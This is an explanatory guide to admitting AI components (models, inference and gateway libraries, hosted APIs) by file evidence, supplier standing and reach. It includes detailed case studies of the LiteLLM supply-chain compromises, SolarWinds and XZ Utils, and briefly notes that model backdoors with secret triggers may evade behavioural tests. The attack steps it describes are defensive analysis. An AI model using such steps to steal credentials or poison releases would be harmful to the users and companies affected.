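A gateway library can't be sealed off as a model can, so the company needs a rule that covers both and sets each component's access. The rule is based on the file evidence, the supplier's standing, and the component's reach, meaning the worst it could do if it were malicious. The company uses the rule to decide whether to admit, quarantine or refuse a component, and what limits to place on its credentials, network connections, data and automatic updates.

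### From three inputs to one decision

The company can grade the file and the supplier separately:

| Grade | File evidence | Supplier standing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A signature or build attestation that names the expected signer or repository and covers every file that will run | Verified identity, track record and accountability |
| Partial | A digest that came through a separate channel, or a signature that covers only some of the files | One of the three missing |
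| Weak | A digest from the download page, or nothing | Two or three missing |

The lower of the two grades sets the component's tier, so a stranger's signed adapter is weak, and so are a respected laboratory's weights with only a hash on the download page. The company should record both grades because the laboratory can confirm its digest in one phone call, while the stranger may need years to build a track record.

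```
decide(component):
    if it is a hosted service: use the checks for services

    if the digest, signer or source is not the expected one:
        return REFUSE

    access = what the component needs to do its job
    reach  = the worst it could do with that access
    tier   = lowest of: file evidence, supplier standing,
             tiers of its dependencies and build tools

    decision, limits = table[reach, tier]
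    if decision is QUARANTINE:
        hold the component until the tests finish
        decision = ADMIT if it passes, otherwise REFUSE
    return decision, limits
```

A mismatch leads to refusal whatever the tier, because somebody may have tampered with the file. A missing signature counts as a mismatch if the supplier's earlier releases had one. If the supplier has never signed anything, the missing signature only lowers the grade.

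| Reach | Strong tier | Partial tier | Weak tier | Limits after admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no credentials or network, and staff check the results | Admit | Admit | Quarantine | Only the data for the task; automatic updates for the strong tier only |
| Medium: reads customers' data or answers them | Admit | Quarantine | Quarantine | No credentials; connections only to the gateway; updates after tests |
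| High: holds credentials, connects to outside services or changes other systems | Admit after a person reviews the release | Quarantine with dummy keys, then review | Refuse | Separate keys with spending caps; connections only to named addresses; updates by hand |

The company has to enforce these limits from outside the component, since malicious code can ignore its own settings.

A refusal needn't be final, because a component's reach depends on how the company deploys it. If the company refuses a charting library because the library runs in the same process as the API keys, it can move the library to a separate process with no keys or network connection and run the procedure again.

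### Supplier tier alone, or tier and reach

A policy that used only the supplier's tier would be easier to automate. A script can look up a supplier in a list, but someone has to know the deployment to judge reach, and two teams may need different decisions about the same library. The extra work is worthwhile because the tier says nothing about how much a malicious release would cost:

expected loss = probability that a malicious release reaches the deployment × damage it can do

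Suppose a malicious version of the signed gateway library has a 0.5% chance of reaching the deployment in a given year, and would cost the company $4 million because the library holds every API key. An unknown model that sorts old support tickets in a sealed sandbox has a 5% chance of being malicious, but it could do only $10,000 of damage, by sorting the tickets badly. These figures and the ones below that build on them are invented.

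| Yearly expected loss | Holds every API key ($4 million) | Sealed sandbox ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed component (0.5%) | $20,000 | $50 |
| Unknown component (5%) | $200,000 | $500 |

The gateway's expected loss is $20,000 and the model's is $500, although the model is ten times as likely to be malicious. Even if the model were certain to be malicious, its expected loss would be $10,000, half the gateway's.

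A policy based on the supplier alone would refuse the model, with its expected loss of $500, and admit the gateway, with its expected loss of $20,000, under few restrictions. A policy that also considered reach would start by restricting the gateway. Separate keys with spending caps might reduce the damage to $400,000 and the expected loss to $2,000. The supplier's tier still matters, since a component from an unknown supplier with access to every API key would have an expected loss of $200,000.

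This comparison assumes that the sandbox works. If a malicious model had a 1% chance of breaking out and reaching the keys, the model's expected loss would rise by 5% × 1% × $4 million, or $2,000. The total of about $2,500 would still be an eighth of the gateway's, but most of it would come from the risk of a sandbox escape.

The probability also depends on the company's own settings. It is the chance that someone publishes a malicious version, multiplied by the chance that the deployment installs it before anyone removes it. For the gateway, a 10% chance of publication and a 5% chance of installation would give the 0.5% above. If automatic updates raised the chance of installation to 50%, the expected loss would rise from $20,000 to $200,000. The procedure therefore allows automatic updates only at low reach, and a hold period is useful elsewhere for the same reason.

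Nobody has reliable figures for how often a particular supplier will publish malware. The company can estimate the damage with more confidence, because it can list the keys and data each component can use. Expected loss is also only an average, so a company that couldn't survive losing $4 million should worry about the gateway more than its expected loss of $20,000 a year implies.

### What a component inherits

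A dependency's code usually runs with all the access of the program that loads it. A signature on the gateway library covers the library's own files, but the installer also fetches other packages that can read the same keys. A component's tier therefore can't be higher than the lowest tier among its dependencies and build tools.

Suppose the gateway library would be in the strong tier by itself but uses a small date-handling package from a pseudonymous developer. The developer has a good ten-year record and a reputation to protect, but nobody has verified their identity, so the package is in the partial tier. This lowers the gateway to partial too. The company can replace the package, run it in a separate process without access to the keys, or copy it into its own repository and maintain it. If the company copies the package, it becomes the supplier and has to fix the package's flaws.

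Build tools are easier to overlook because they may not appear in the finished file or the company's lockfile. The first LiteLLM compromise began with one such tool, the security scanner Trivy. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends that developers track the origin of a model and its derivatives, including the training libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build it. It also suggests recording the versions and features of compilers and build tools, but gives this low priority. That seems too low for quantized models, because Liu and Tsai found that an exact rebuild can depend on those details.

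Trust in a quantized model depends on both its source weights and the program that converted them. If the company converts a laboratory's signed weights with a program from an unknown supplier, the resulting model still warrants little trust.

The inheritance rule makes large libraries more likely to fall into the weak tier, because many have dozens of dependencies and one from an unknown supplier is enough. But the rule doesn't account for the number of dependencies. If a library had 100 dependencies in the strong tier, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a year, the chance of at least one malicious release would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. For a high-reach component, the company should therefore prefer a library with few dependencies, even when one with more dependencies is in the same tier.

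### The support assistant's components

The procedure gives these results for the three components that arrive as files, assuming that the gateway does use the date-handling package:

| Component | Tier | Reach | Decision | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized model | Weak: a hash from the registry's page and an unfamiliar account | Medium: answers customers | Quarantine | No keys or outbound connections; the company pins its own hash of the tested files |
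| Inference library | Strong: the expected signature and build attestation, and a long-established project | Medium: reads customers' questions | Admit | Runs on the model's sealed machine; updates after tests |
| Gateway library | Partial: strong by itself, but it inherits the package's tier | High: holds the API keys | Quarantine with dummy keys, then review | One capped key for each provider; connections only to the two models; updates by hand |

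The quantized model's tier no longer depends on whether a script tests for "hash-verified" or "unknown" first, because the lower of the two always applies. But passing quarantine doesn't rule out a backdoor, so the company would do better to quantize the laboratory's weights itself. If the laboratory signs its weights and the quantizing program comes from an established project, the new copy will be in the strong tier.

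The inference library runs as ordinary code, so a malicious version could do more than a file of weights. It therefore gets the same sealed machine as the model. Even there, without keys, it can read the questions and change the answers, so its reach is medium.

The company can run each new gateway release with dummy keys and watch where it tries to connect. Malware that waits for a real key or a certain date would pass this test, so someone also has to read the changes. Even if the gateway can connect only to the hosted model's provider, malicious code could still send stolen data to the attacker's own account with that provider.

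### The hosted model has no file to check

The company installs some software to use the hosted model, usually a client library, and this software goes through the ordinary procedure. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre warn of API wrappers that look legitimate but secretly send data elsewhere. The model stays with the provider, so the company has to combine four weaker kinds of evidence.

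The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests contract terms that restrict training on customers' data, set continuity requirements and divide responsibilities. It also advises organisations to ensure that suppliers report incidents when they discover them. NIST adds that an agreement can specify how each party will show that it has met its responsibilities. A contract gives the provider a reason to behave well and may entitle the customer to compensation if something goes wrong, but it doesn't detect problems. A small customer may also have to accept the provider's standard terms.

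**Version commitments.** A provider can offer a dated version of its model and promise not to change it before a stated day. This is weaker than pinning a hash, because the provider controls what the version name refers to and the customer has no digest to compare. The provider might keep the weights the same but change the filters or hidden instructions around them. When the provider retires the version, the customer has to move to another one, even if it hasn't finished testing.

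The company can test a model's behaviour by sending it the same questions every day and looking for changes in the answers. It needs to allow for ordinary variation, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. The Australian guidance recommends testing at the start and periodically afterwards, and protecting the reference results from tampering. Rare changes are hard to find this way. If a change affects one question in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 randomly chosen questions for a 95% chance of including one that shows it. If a change appears only in response to a secret trigger phrase, the tests may never reveal it.

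**Remote attestation.** Some processors can measure the software they load into a protected area and sign the measurement with a key built into the chip. A customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with an expected value. This helps only if the provider offers the service and the measurement includes the weights. Even then, a customer who can't inspect the weights learns only that they haven't changed. The customer also has to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has found a way to extract the key.

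The company has more direct control over what the hosted model can see and do than over the model itself. It can remove names and account numbers from questions before sending them, and require a separate check before an answer triggers a refund or any other action. It can also keep a second provider ready. In the survey for the Plexal and Oxford paper, 28% of participants said their organisations had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems, although that is probably only five of 18 people.

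### What official guidance and law require

None of the main published documents sorts suppliers into tiers such as "signed" and "unknown". Besides the Australian and NIST guidance, a company might consult the Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework. OpenSSF's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) Project* describes it as a guide for organisations that use open-source software in their own development. According to OpenSSF, Microsoft built the framework, has used it internally since 2019 and later donated it to the foundation. The fourth document is the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), a law on products with digital elements, such as connected devices and software.

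| Document | What it asks for | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance | Due diligence on vendors, checks on files, tests, and a registry of approved model versions | No formal ranking, but priority for suppliers of critical security functions |
| NIST's profile | Verification of each acquired component's integrity, provenance and security, with scans and tests before use | Tasks, as high, medium or low priority |
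| S2C2F | 25 requirements, from an inventory of components to rebuilding them from source | The organisation that uses the components, on four levels |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Due diligence, so that third-party components don't compromise the product's security | Products, by their function and the harm they could cause |

The first three are voluntary. The Australian guidance comes closest to the procedure above, because it combines checks on the supplier and the file with least privilege, the practice of giving software only the permissions it needs. It recommends testing each new version of a model before approving it, but leaves each organisation to decide how much evidence each permission requires.

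NIST gives high priority to checking acquired models, including their weights, adapters and configuration. But its profile covers only model development and the integration of models into other software, not deployment or operation, so the company can't use it to decide which network connections a running gateway should have. NIST also describes the profile as a starting point for a risk-based approach, not a checklist.

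An organisation that follows the S2C2F levels in order could install a malicious release faster at level 2 than at level 1, where it updates packages by hand. Under Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide*, an organisation starts to check the integrity of packages and update them automatically at level 2, but doesn't have to scan them for malware or enforce provenance until level 3. Automatic updates do fix known flaws sooner, as Microsoft says, but a company whose gateway holds many keys should have the level 3 checks in place first. Microsoft recommends level 3 as the goal for most adopters and describes level 4, where organisations rebuild packages on infrastructure they trust, as an aspiration.

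S2C2F was written for software packages. In an undated working outline, OpenSSF contributors consider how to extend it to models and data from public registries such as Hugging Face.

Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build third-party components into a product, including open-source software that nobody sells. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the law, the right amount of diligence depends on the component's risk. A manufacturer might check the component's update history, search vulnerability databases, run extra tests, or look for the CE marking, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules. If it finds a flaw, it should tell the component's maintainer and fix the problem in its own product.

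OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, explains that the duties fall mainly on products placed on the market, not on the components inside them. A company that only runs a support assistant on its own website is probably not a manufacturer under the Act, but it probably would be if it sold a device or an app with the assistant inside. Under the Act as adopted, the main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

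The Act ranks products by something close to reach. Firewalls, for example, are in a class that an outside body must assess, partly because a flaw in one could affect many other systems. A product that merely contains a firewall doesn't join that class, so the Act's classes have no equivalent of the inheritance rule. The manufacturer must still handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including every component.

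Small open-source projects may eventually get help producing evidence. The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others assess whether a project meets some or all of the Act's requirements. Such an assessment could give a manufacturer a reason to trust a project that has no company behind it.

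### Where the check runs

The company also has to make sure that its systems run only what the procedure has admitted. On Kubernetes, it can do this with an admission check, which allows or blocks a pod (a group of containers that run together) based on its description, before it starts. The check can require a particular digest or signer for each container image.

Models often arrive separately from the container that runs them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined four delivery routes in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. On two of these routes, no admission check can link the model named in the pod's description to the bytes that arrive.

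| Delivery route | What fetches the model | Can an admission check bind the name to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| A container image that runs beside the model server | The container runtime | Yes |
| A container image that Kubernetes mounts as a read-only folder | Kubernetes itself | Yes |
| A container image that KServe downloads and unpacks | KServe's storage initializer | No |
| Loose files from cloud storage or Hugging Face | KServe's storage initializer | No |

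The storage initializer is a program that downloads the model after the admission check has finished. The check could look up the model's name and record its digest in advance, but someone could point the name at different files before the download begins. Kliukovkin considers loose files the most common arrangement, based on KServe's documentation and default settings rather than a count of deployments.

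For the two routes marked "Yes", the pod's description has to identify the image by digest, because a tag can be reassigned to a different image. Existing admission tools also need custom configuration before they can read the reference to a mounted model image.

Kliukovkin proposed closing the gap on the other routes by having the storage initializer check the files itself. The user would give an expected digest, a signer for an OMS signature, or both. In "enforce" mode, the model doesn't start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the verifier. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore shut the service down by deleting the signature, but that is better than running the attacker's model. A "warn" mode, meant for migration, reports the failure but starts the model anyway, so it provides no protection.

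The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared, and its first version does not cover container images that KServe unpacks. It also checks the files only once, so if the model server crashes and restarts within the same pod, it reloads the same copy without a new check, even if another container in the pod has changed it.

Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing would add to a download. The largest test file was 140 gigabytes, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision.

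| Median time | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53% to the download time for the larger file. That increase was due more to the test machine's disk than to hashing. The second pass took 1,186 seconds, or about 118 megabytes a second, close to the disk's limit of 131. A faster disk would reduce the added time considerably. The download ran at only about 63 megabytes a second, so the processor had plenty of time to hash the data as it arrived. On a very fast connection, hashing might slow the download. The tests covered only SHA-256 digests, and nobody has yet measured how long checking signatures takes in this design.

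Startup time also differs between the routes. Kliukovkin compared three of them, leaving out the one in which KServe unpacks an image, on a single cloud machine with the storage close by. With the 140-gigabyte file, the first start took 4,586 seconds from a mounted image and 2,319 seconds from loose files. The mounted image was slower because Kubernetes writes the image to disk and then unpacks it. Kubernetes keeps the unpacked image, so later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds. KServe downloaded the loose files again each time, which took about 41 minutes. Kliukovkin wrote the code for mounted images, but has published the test software and raw data so others can repeat the measurements.

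For the support assistant, the company could pack its approved model into a container image, sign the image, and set the admission check to accept only that signature and digest. The first start on each machine would be slower than with loose files, but later starts there would be much faster.

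## What happens when a trusted supplier is compromised

An admission check that requires a supplier's signature will admit malware that the supplier's own systems have signed. This happened to users of LiteLLM on 21 October 2026. Seven months earlier, attackers had published malicious LiteLLM releases by a simpler route, and the project responded by adopting many of the protections that put a supplier in the top tier.

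### The March compromise

The first attack began with a different supplier, Aqua Security. Many projects run its security scanner, Trivy, on their code before each release. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Boost Security Labs, 2026) describes how a group that security firms call TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a malicious version on 19 March. The group also moved 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made build step, to malicious code, so even projects that had pinned one of those tags got the malware.

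LiteLLM's pipeline hadn't pinned Trivy at all. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name two other causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. When the pipeline ran its routine security scan, the malicious version of Trivy could read all of those credentials.

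At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon after by 1.82.8. They bypassed the project's release pipeline and did not change its source repository. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* cites Endor Labs, which found code in both releases that was not in the repository. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's server code. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, then sent them to a domain that resembled the project's own.

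A mistake in the startup file helped expose the attack. The file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, a developer whose machine had frozen traced the problem to the new package and published his findings.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which over 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above the 1,700 or so installs a minute that LiteLLM normally gets across all its versions. Over two and a half hours, the rate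 is about 780 a minute, from which PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest version.

People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the project builds that image with pinned dependencies and doesn't use the PyPI packages that the attackers replaced.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, Help Net Security reports. A company whose domain appears in the archive has good reason to replace any credentials that might be there, although this doesn't prove that anyone broke into its systems.

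### What the project changed

Within a week, LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, through a new pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff had planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so a malicious scanner would find no publishing credentials to steal. Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI token. The project also began signing its container images, so users could recognise a genuine release even if someone stole the project's registry credentials.

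IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that by October the project also routed releases through a private repository and required an account tied to one specific office laptop to publish them.

These changes were a sensible response to the March attack, but the new system still relied on GitHub to control who could change the pipeline and who could approve a release.

### The October compromise

LiteLLM's first account, published on the day of the attack, suggested that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and taken GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal system. The root cause analysis by Wang replaced that account on 23 October. It describes these steps:

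1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after a two-factor login, so the attacker didn't have to pass that check again.
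3. The attacker added workflows to branches of internal repositories. These workflows sent out any secrets that the build system could read, including the tokens of two engineers who maintained the project.
4. The attacker proposed a change to the private release repository that would make it fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. The repository's approval rules blocked the proposal, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable them and pushed the change directly.
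5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The final step would normally have required the account tied to the office laptop. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to deliver bug fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The stricter rule might not have helped, since, as Wang acknowledges, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it.

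One owner's account could override both the repository's restrictions and the approval rule, so these controls were not very independent. The first day's report had claimed that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

LiteLLM's release pipeline fetched code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm repository. LiteLLM says the pipeline then "built, signed and published" malicious version 1.107.0. The official source tag for that version was clean, according to IT-Administrator, so an engineer who read the code there would have found nothing wrong.

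As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It also tried to read the gateway's database, where LiteLLM can store the keys for its users' model providers. About four and a half hours after the malware sent out the first victims' data, the security firm Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking.

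The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images were available for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker registry.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Initial opening | Credentials stolen through Trivy | A master key left active since May |
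| Who built the release | The attackers | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Malware in the official source repository | No | No |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min according to PyPI, about 40 min according to LiteLLM | 1 h 44 min |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container image | Clean | Malicious for 2 h 34 min |

*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the figure of 49,000, which Wiz estimated from public download data. The article also says the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. The download count can't establish that, because one build machine may download the same package many times a day and the count leaves out people who used the container image.

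The estimate suggests that a smaller share of users took the newest version than in March. At LiteLLM's usual rate of 23 million downloads a week, users would have downloaded it about 230,000 times in the hour and forty minutes before quarantine, so roughly one in five downloads was malicious. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack. However, the two counts may not be directly comparable, and downloads vary with the time of day.

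The container image, which had been the safe choice in March, was malicious in October for 50 minutes longer than the PyPI package. Anyone who deployed the tag "latest" or "main-stable" during that time got the malware. A company that had switched to the official image because of the March attack would have been safe in October only if it had pinned the image's digest.

### Mistral AI's Python package

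Between the two LiteLLM attacks, the worm that struck TanStack also infected mistralai, Mistral AI's client library on PyPI for calling its hosted models. According to LiteLLM, mistralai was one of only two Python packages in the campaign. The malware in version 2.4.6 ran when a program imported the library, so a company could lose its credentials even if it had never downloaded a model and Mistral's servers were working normally.

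LiteLLM escaped this attack because it sends its own web requests to Mistral instead of installing the client library. Other companies that use a hosted model can do the same if they need only a few simple requests. They would have to maintain that code themselves but would have one fewer supplier to trust.

At least some packages in the campaign, including TanStack's malicious npm releases, had valid provenance. It is unclear whether the Python package mistralai 2.4.6 did too. The TanStack releases are not enough to tell, because mistralai was on a different registry and the attacker may have published it another way.

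### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Both LiteLLM compromises were discovered within hours. Two older attacks lasted much longer, and in both the malicious files had genuine signatures.

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers broke into SolarWinds' build system and installed an implant that replaced a source file while Orion was being compiled. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The malicious updates began in March 2020. The security firm FireEye exposed them in December, after finding that the attackers had broken into its network. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a malicious update.

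XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. Part of the code that activated it was in the release archive but missing from the public repository. About five weeks later, engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins took half a second longer than usual. Most stable Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version.

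Attackers compromised the build system of SolarWinds, an honest supplier. In the XZ Utils case, the person who signed the release was the attacker, so storing the project's keys more securely would not have helped.

### Which checks would have worked

The table below shows whether each of five checks a customer might have used would have caught each malicious release. "Blocked" means the check would have rejected the release, and "passed" means it would have accepted it. "Probably" marks an inference. "None to check" means the supplier didn't provide that kind of evidence at the time.

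| Malicious release | Pinned earlier hash | Registry's own hash | Signature | Any provenance | Provenance with a pinned source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | Blocked | Passed | None to check | None to check | None to check |
| TanStack on npm, May 2026 | Blocked | Probably passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Mistral AI on PyPI, May 2026 | Blocked | Probably passed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
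| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | Blocked | Probably passed | Probably passed | Probably passed | Probably passed |
| LiteLLM container image, October 2026 | Blocked | Probably passed | Passed | Probably passed | Probably blocked |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Blocked | Probably passed | Passed | None to check | None to check |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Blocked | Probably passed | Passed | None to check | None to check |

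For SolarWinds and XZ Utils, "registry's own hash" means the hash published on the site that offered the download. A malicious file normally has a correct hash there, like any other file.

Pinning the hash of an earlier version blocked the malicious versions, but only until someone updated the pin. A SolarWinds customer who updated once a quarter would have approved a malicious version during a routine update, because no warning appeared for about nine months.

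Where releases came with no evidence to check, a strict rule would have rejected the earlier legitimate ones as well as the malicious one. A customer who wanted to use LiteLLM in March would therefore have had to make an exception, which would also have let in the malicious versions. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, the malicious March uploads would have stood out for lacking them, because an attacker with only a PyPI token can't produce an attestation from the project's workflow. PyPI recommends trusted publishing partly for this reason.

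Provenance would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The official source code was clean, and the implant changed the code during the build, so an ordinary build record would have listed the correct repository and commit. An independent rebuild would have been more likely to expose the attack, if SolarWinds' builds were reproducible.

### The source check in October

The container image is the only entry in the table where specifying the expected source might have stopped an attack that passed signature verification. The security firm Socket found that the image's build record named Berri-AI/litellm as its source, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. A program that required an exact match would have rejected the image, but a person skimming the record might easily have missed the extra hyphen.

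This is an inference, because no customer is known to have run the check. It assumes that LiteLLM's earlier images named the real repository in the same field, and that customers had a tool that read it. The attacker also controlled the workflow and might have been able to falsify the record if they had expected anyone to check it.

The same check would probably have missed the compromise of the Python package. Its attestation presumably named the project's own private release repository as the publisher. The attacker had changed where the workflow fetched its code, and a customer who checked only the workflow's identity would have found the expected one.

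The attacker used a lookalike repository but, with the owner's token, could have pushed the malicious code to BerriAI/litellm itself, as GHAPPIER's attacker did with a smaller project. The source check would then have passed for the container image too. The attacker may have avoided the real repository because other developers were more likely to notice a change there. The check is worth having, but in October it would have worked only because the attacker chose to use a lookalike.

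A more demanding check compares the contents of the release with the official source. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images with their matching commits. The same check would probably have exposed both malicious releases of LiteLLM, since the official repository didn't contain the malware. The October release would have been harder to examine because the malware was compiled and PyPI had seven builds for different systems, but the extra Python startup files should have had no counterpart in the source.

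The procedure for the support assistant requires a person to review each new gateway release. The two attacks show that the reviewer has to open the package the company will install. If she reads only the changes on GitHub, she will approve a malicious release whose source looks clean.

### Fast updates and wide access

Companies that rely only on supplier tiers tend to install updates from their most trusted suppliers automatically, because they assume those releases need less checking. This makes an attack on such a supplier more effective. The malicious LiteLLM package was on PyPI for 104 minutes in October. A company that installed the newest version once a week, at a random time, had about a 1% chance of installing the malicious one. The chance was about 7% with daily installation, and with hourly installation it was certain.

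The risk also grows with the number of machines. If a company has 50 build jobs that each install the newest version once a day at independent random times, the chance that at least one gets the malware rises to about 98%. One malicious installation may be enough if that job can read a publishing token or a cloud key. A shared lockfile removes this problem.

Delaying updates gives less protection against a patient attacker. In the SolarWinds case, the malicious versions stayed available for so long that updating monthly instead of daily made little difference.

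A compromised supplier does more damage when its software has access to credentials. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline to improve security, which gave the scanner access to the credentials needed to publish LiteLLM. Kiran Raj of Endor Labs, quoted by ITPro, sees a pattern in TeamPCP's choice of security tools, which often run where valuable secrets are available. Trend Micro found that the March campaign had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure, but that AI gateways were valuable to the attackers because they hold so many API keys and cloud credentials.

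A company can trust a scanner's results without giving the scanner access to anything beyond the code it scans. Trivy, for example, doesn't need a PyPI token. LiteLLM addressed unnecessary access in its own pipeline with a plan to isolate its security scans. The company behind the support assistant should check whether its build jobs give scanners credentials they don't need.

### From one supplier to the next

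Attackers can use credentials stolen from one victim to compromise others. Four days after the malicious Trivy release, TeamPCP hijacked all 35 version tags of a GitHub Action for KICS, another security scanner, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*. The attack on LiteLLM came the next day. The same campaign also compromised telnyx, another Python package, and the malicious release was available on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

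This weakens the earlier rule that a component's tier can't be higher than its build tools' tier. The rule is still useful for finding obscure dependencies, but Trivy was a well-known scanner from an established security firm. Most companies would have placed it in a high tier, so applying the rule wouldn't have lowered LiteLLM's tier. To respond in time, a customer would have had to know that LiteLLM's pipeline ran an unpinned copy of Trivy and act on that in the five days between the two attacks.

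The earlier estimate of a 9.5% yearly chance of a malicious release for a library with 100 dependencies assumed that the risks were independent. They aren't independent if an attacker can use credentials stolen from one supplier to reach another. In the extreme case where all 100 dependencies were always compromised together, the yearly chance of any malicious release would be only 0.1%, the same as for a single dependency, but the company would have to deal with 100 malicious releases at once. The expected number of malicious releases is 0.1 a year in both cases.

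If two gateway libraries use the same scanner in their release pipelines, one stolen credential could lead to malicious versions of both. A company should therefore expect bad releases to come in clusters, and it shouldn't assume that a backup component will be safe when the main one is compromised.

Both LiteLLM attacks also followed a failure to finish revoking credentials. SOCRadar traces the March campaign to a credential that had been rotated but not fully revoked. In October, the attacker used a master key that LiteLLM's team had marked for revocation four and a half months earlier. In the meantime, customers would have seen nothing wrong with the supplier's signatures in either case.

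### A record of past conduct

Under the procedure above, LiteLLM's file evidence would have counted as weak in March and might well have counted as strong by October. A policy that promoted suppliers for adding these protections would have given LiteLLM more freedom shortly before its pipeline signed malware.

Independent audits have a similar limit. On 8 September, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how well an organisation's controls worked over a past period. By then, the exposed master key had been active for more than three months. The approval rule changed only in the week of the attack, so no audit in September could have covered it.

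The protections still reduced the number of people who could publish a malicious release. In March, one scan by a malicious tool exposed the credentials the attackers needed. In October, the attacker had to steal a GitHub owner's token, and then spent eleven days collecting other tokens and finding a way to alter the release repository. Someone with less access or patience might have failed. But the protections couldn't show what a person with enough access would do next.

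A long record of good releases can be part of an attack. Jia Tan earned the power to publish the XZ Utils backdoor by making useful contributions to the project. If a policy grants more access after a certain number of good releases, a patient attacker can work out how long to wait. The company's procedure makes building up such a record less rewarding because it bases access on what a component needs to do its job.

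After two compromises in seven months, the support assistant's company might reasonably put LiteLLM in a lower tier or choose another gateway. A competitor with no known incidents may have better security, but it may also have been luckier, attracted less attention, or failed to notice an intrusion. LiteLLM published a detailed account of its mistakes within two days, which gives customers more to judge it by than they have for many suppliers. Changing gateways might reduce the chance of a malicious release but not the damage from one, because the new gateway would need the same keys.

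## Limiting the damage and withdrawing trust

Whichever gateway library the company chooses, an attacker may publish a malicious version of it with the supplier's valid signature. The company needs safeguards that still work when that happens, and a way to withdraw trust afterwards without rejecting every older release.

### Waiting before an update

A hold period is a fixed delay between a release's publication and its first permitted use. It gives other people time to find a malicious release and remove it. The table compares two hold periods with how long each malicious release stayed available.

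| Malicious release | Time available | One-day hold | Seven-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Long enough | Long enough |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Long enough | Long enough |
| LiteLLM container image, October 2026 | 2 h 34 min | Long enough | Long enough |
| telnyx on PyPI, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Long enough | Long enough |
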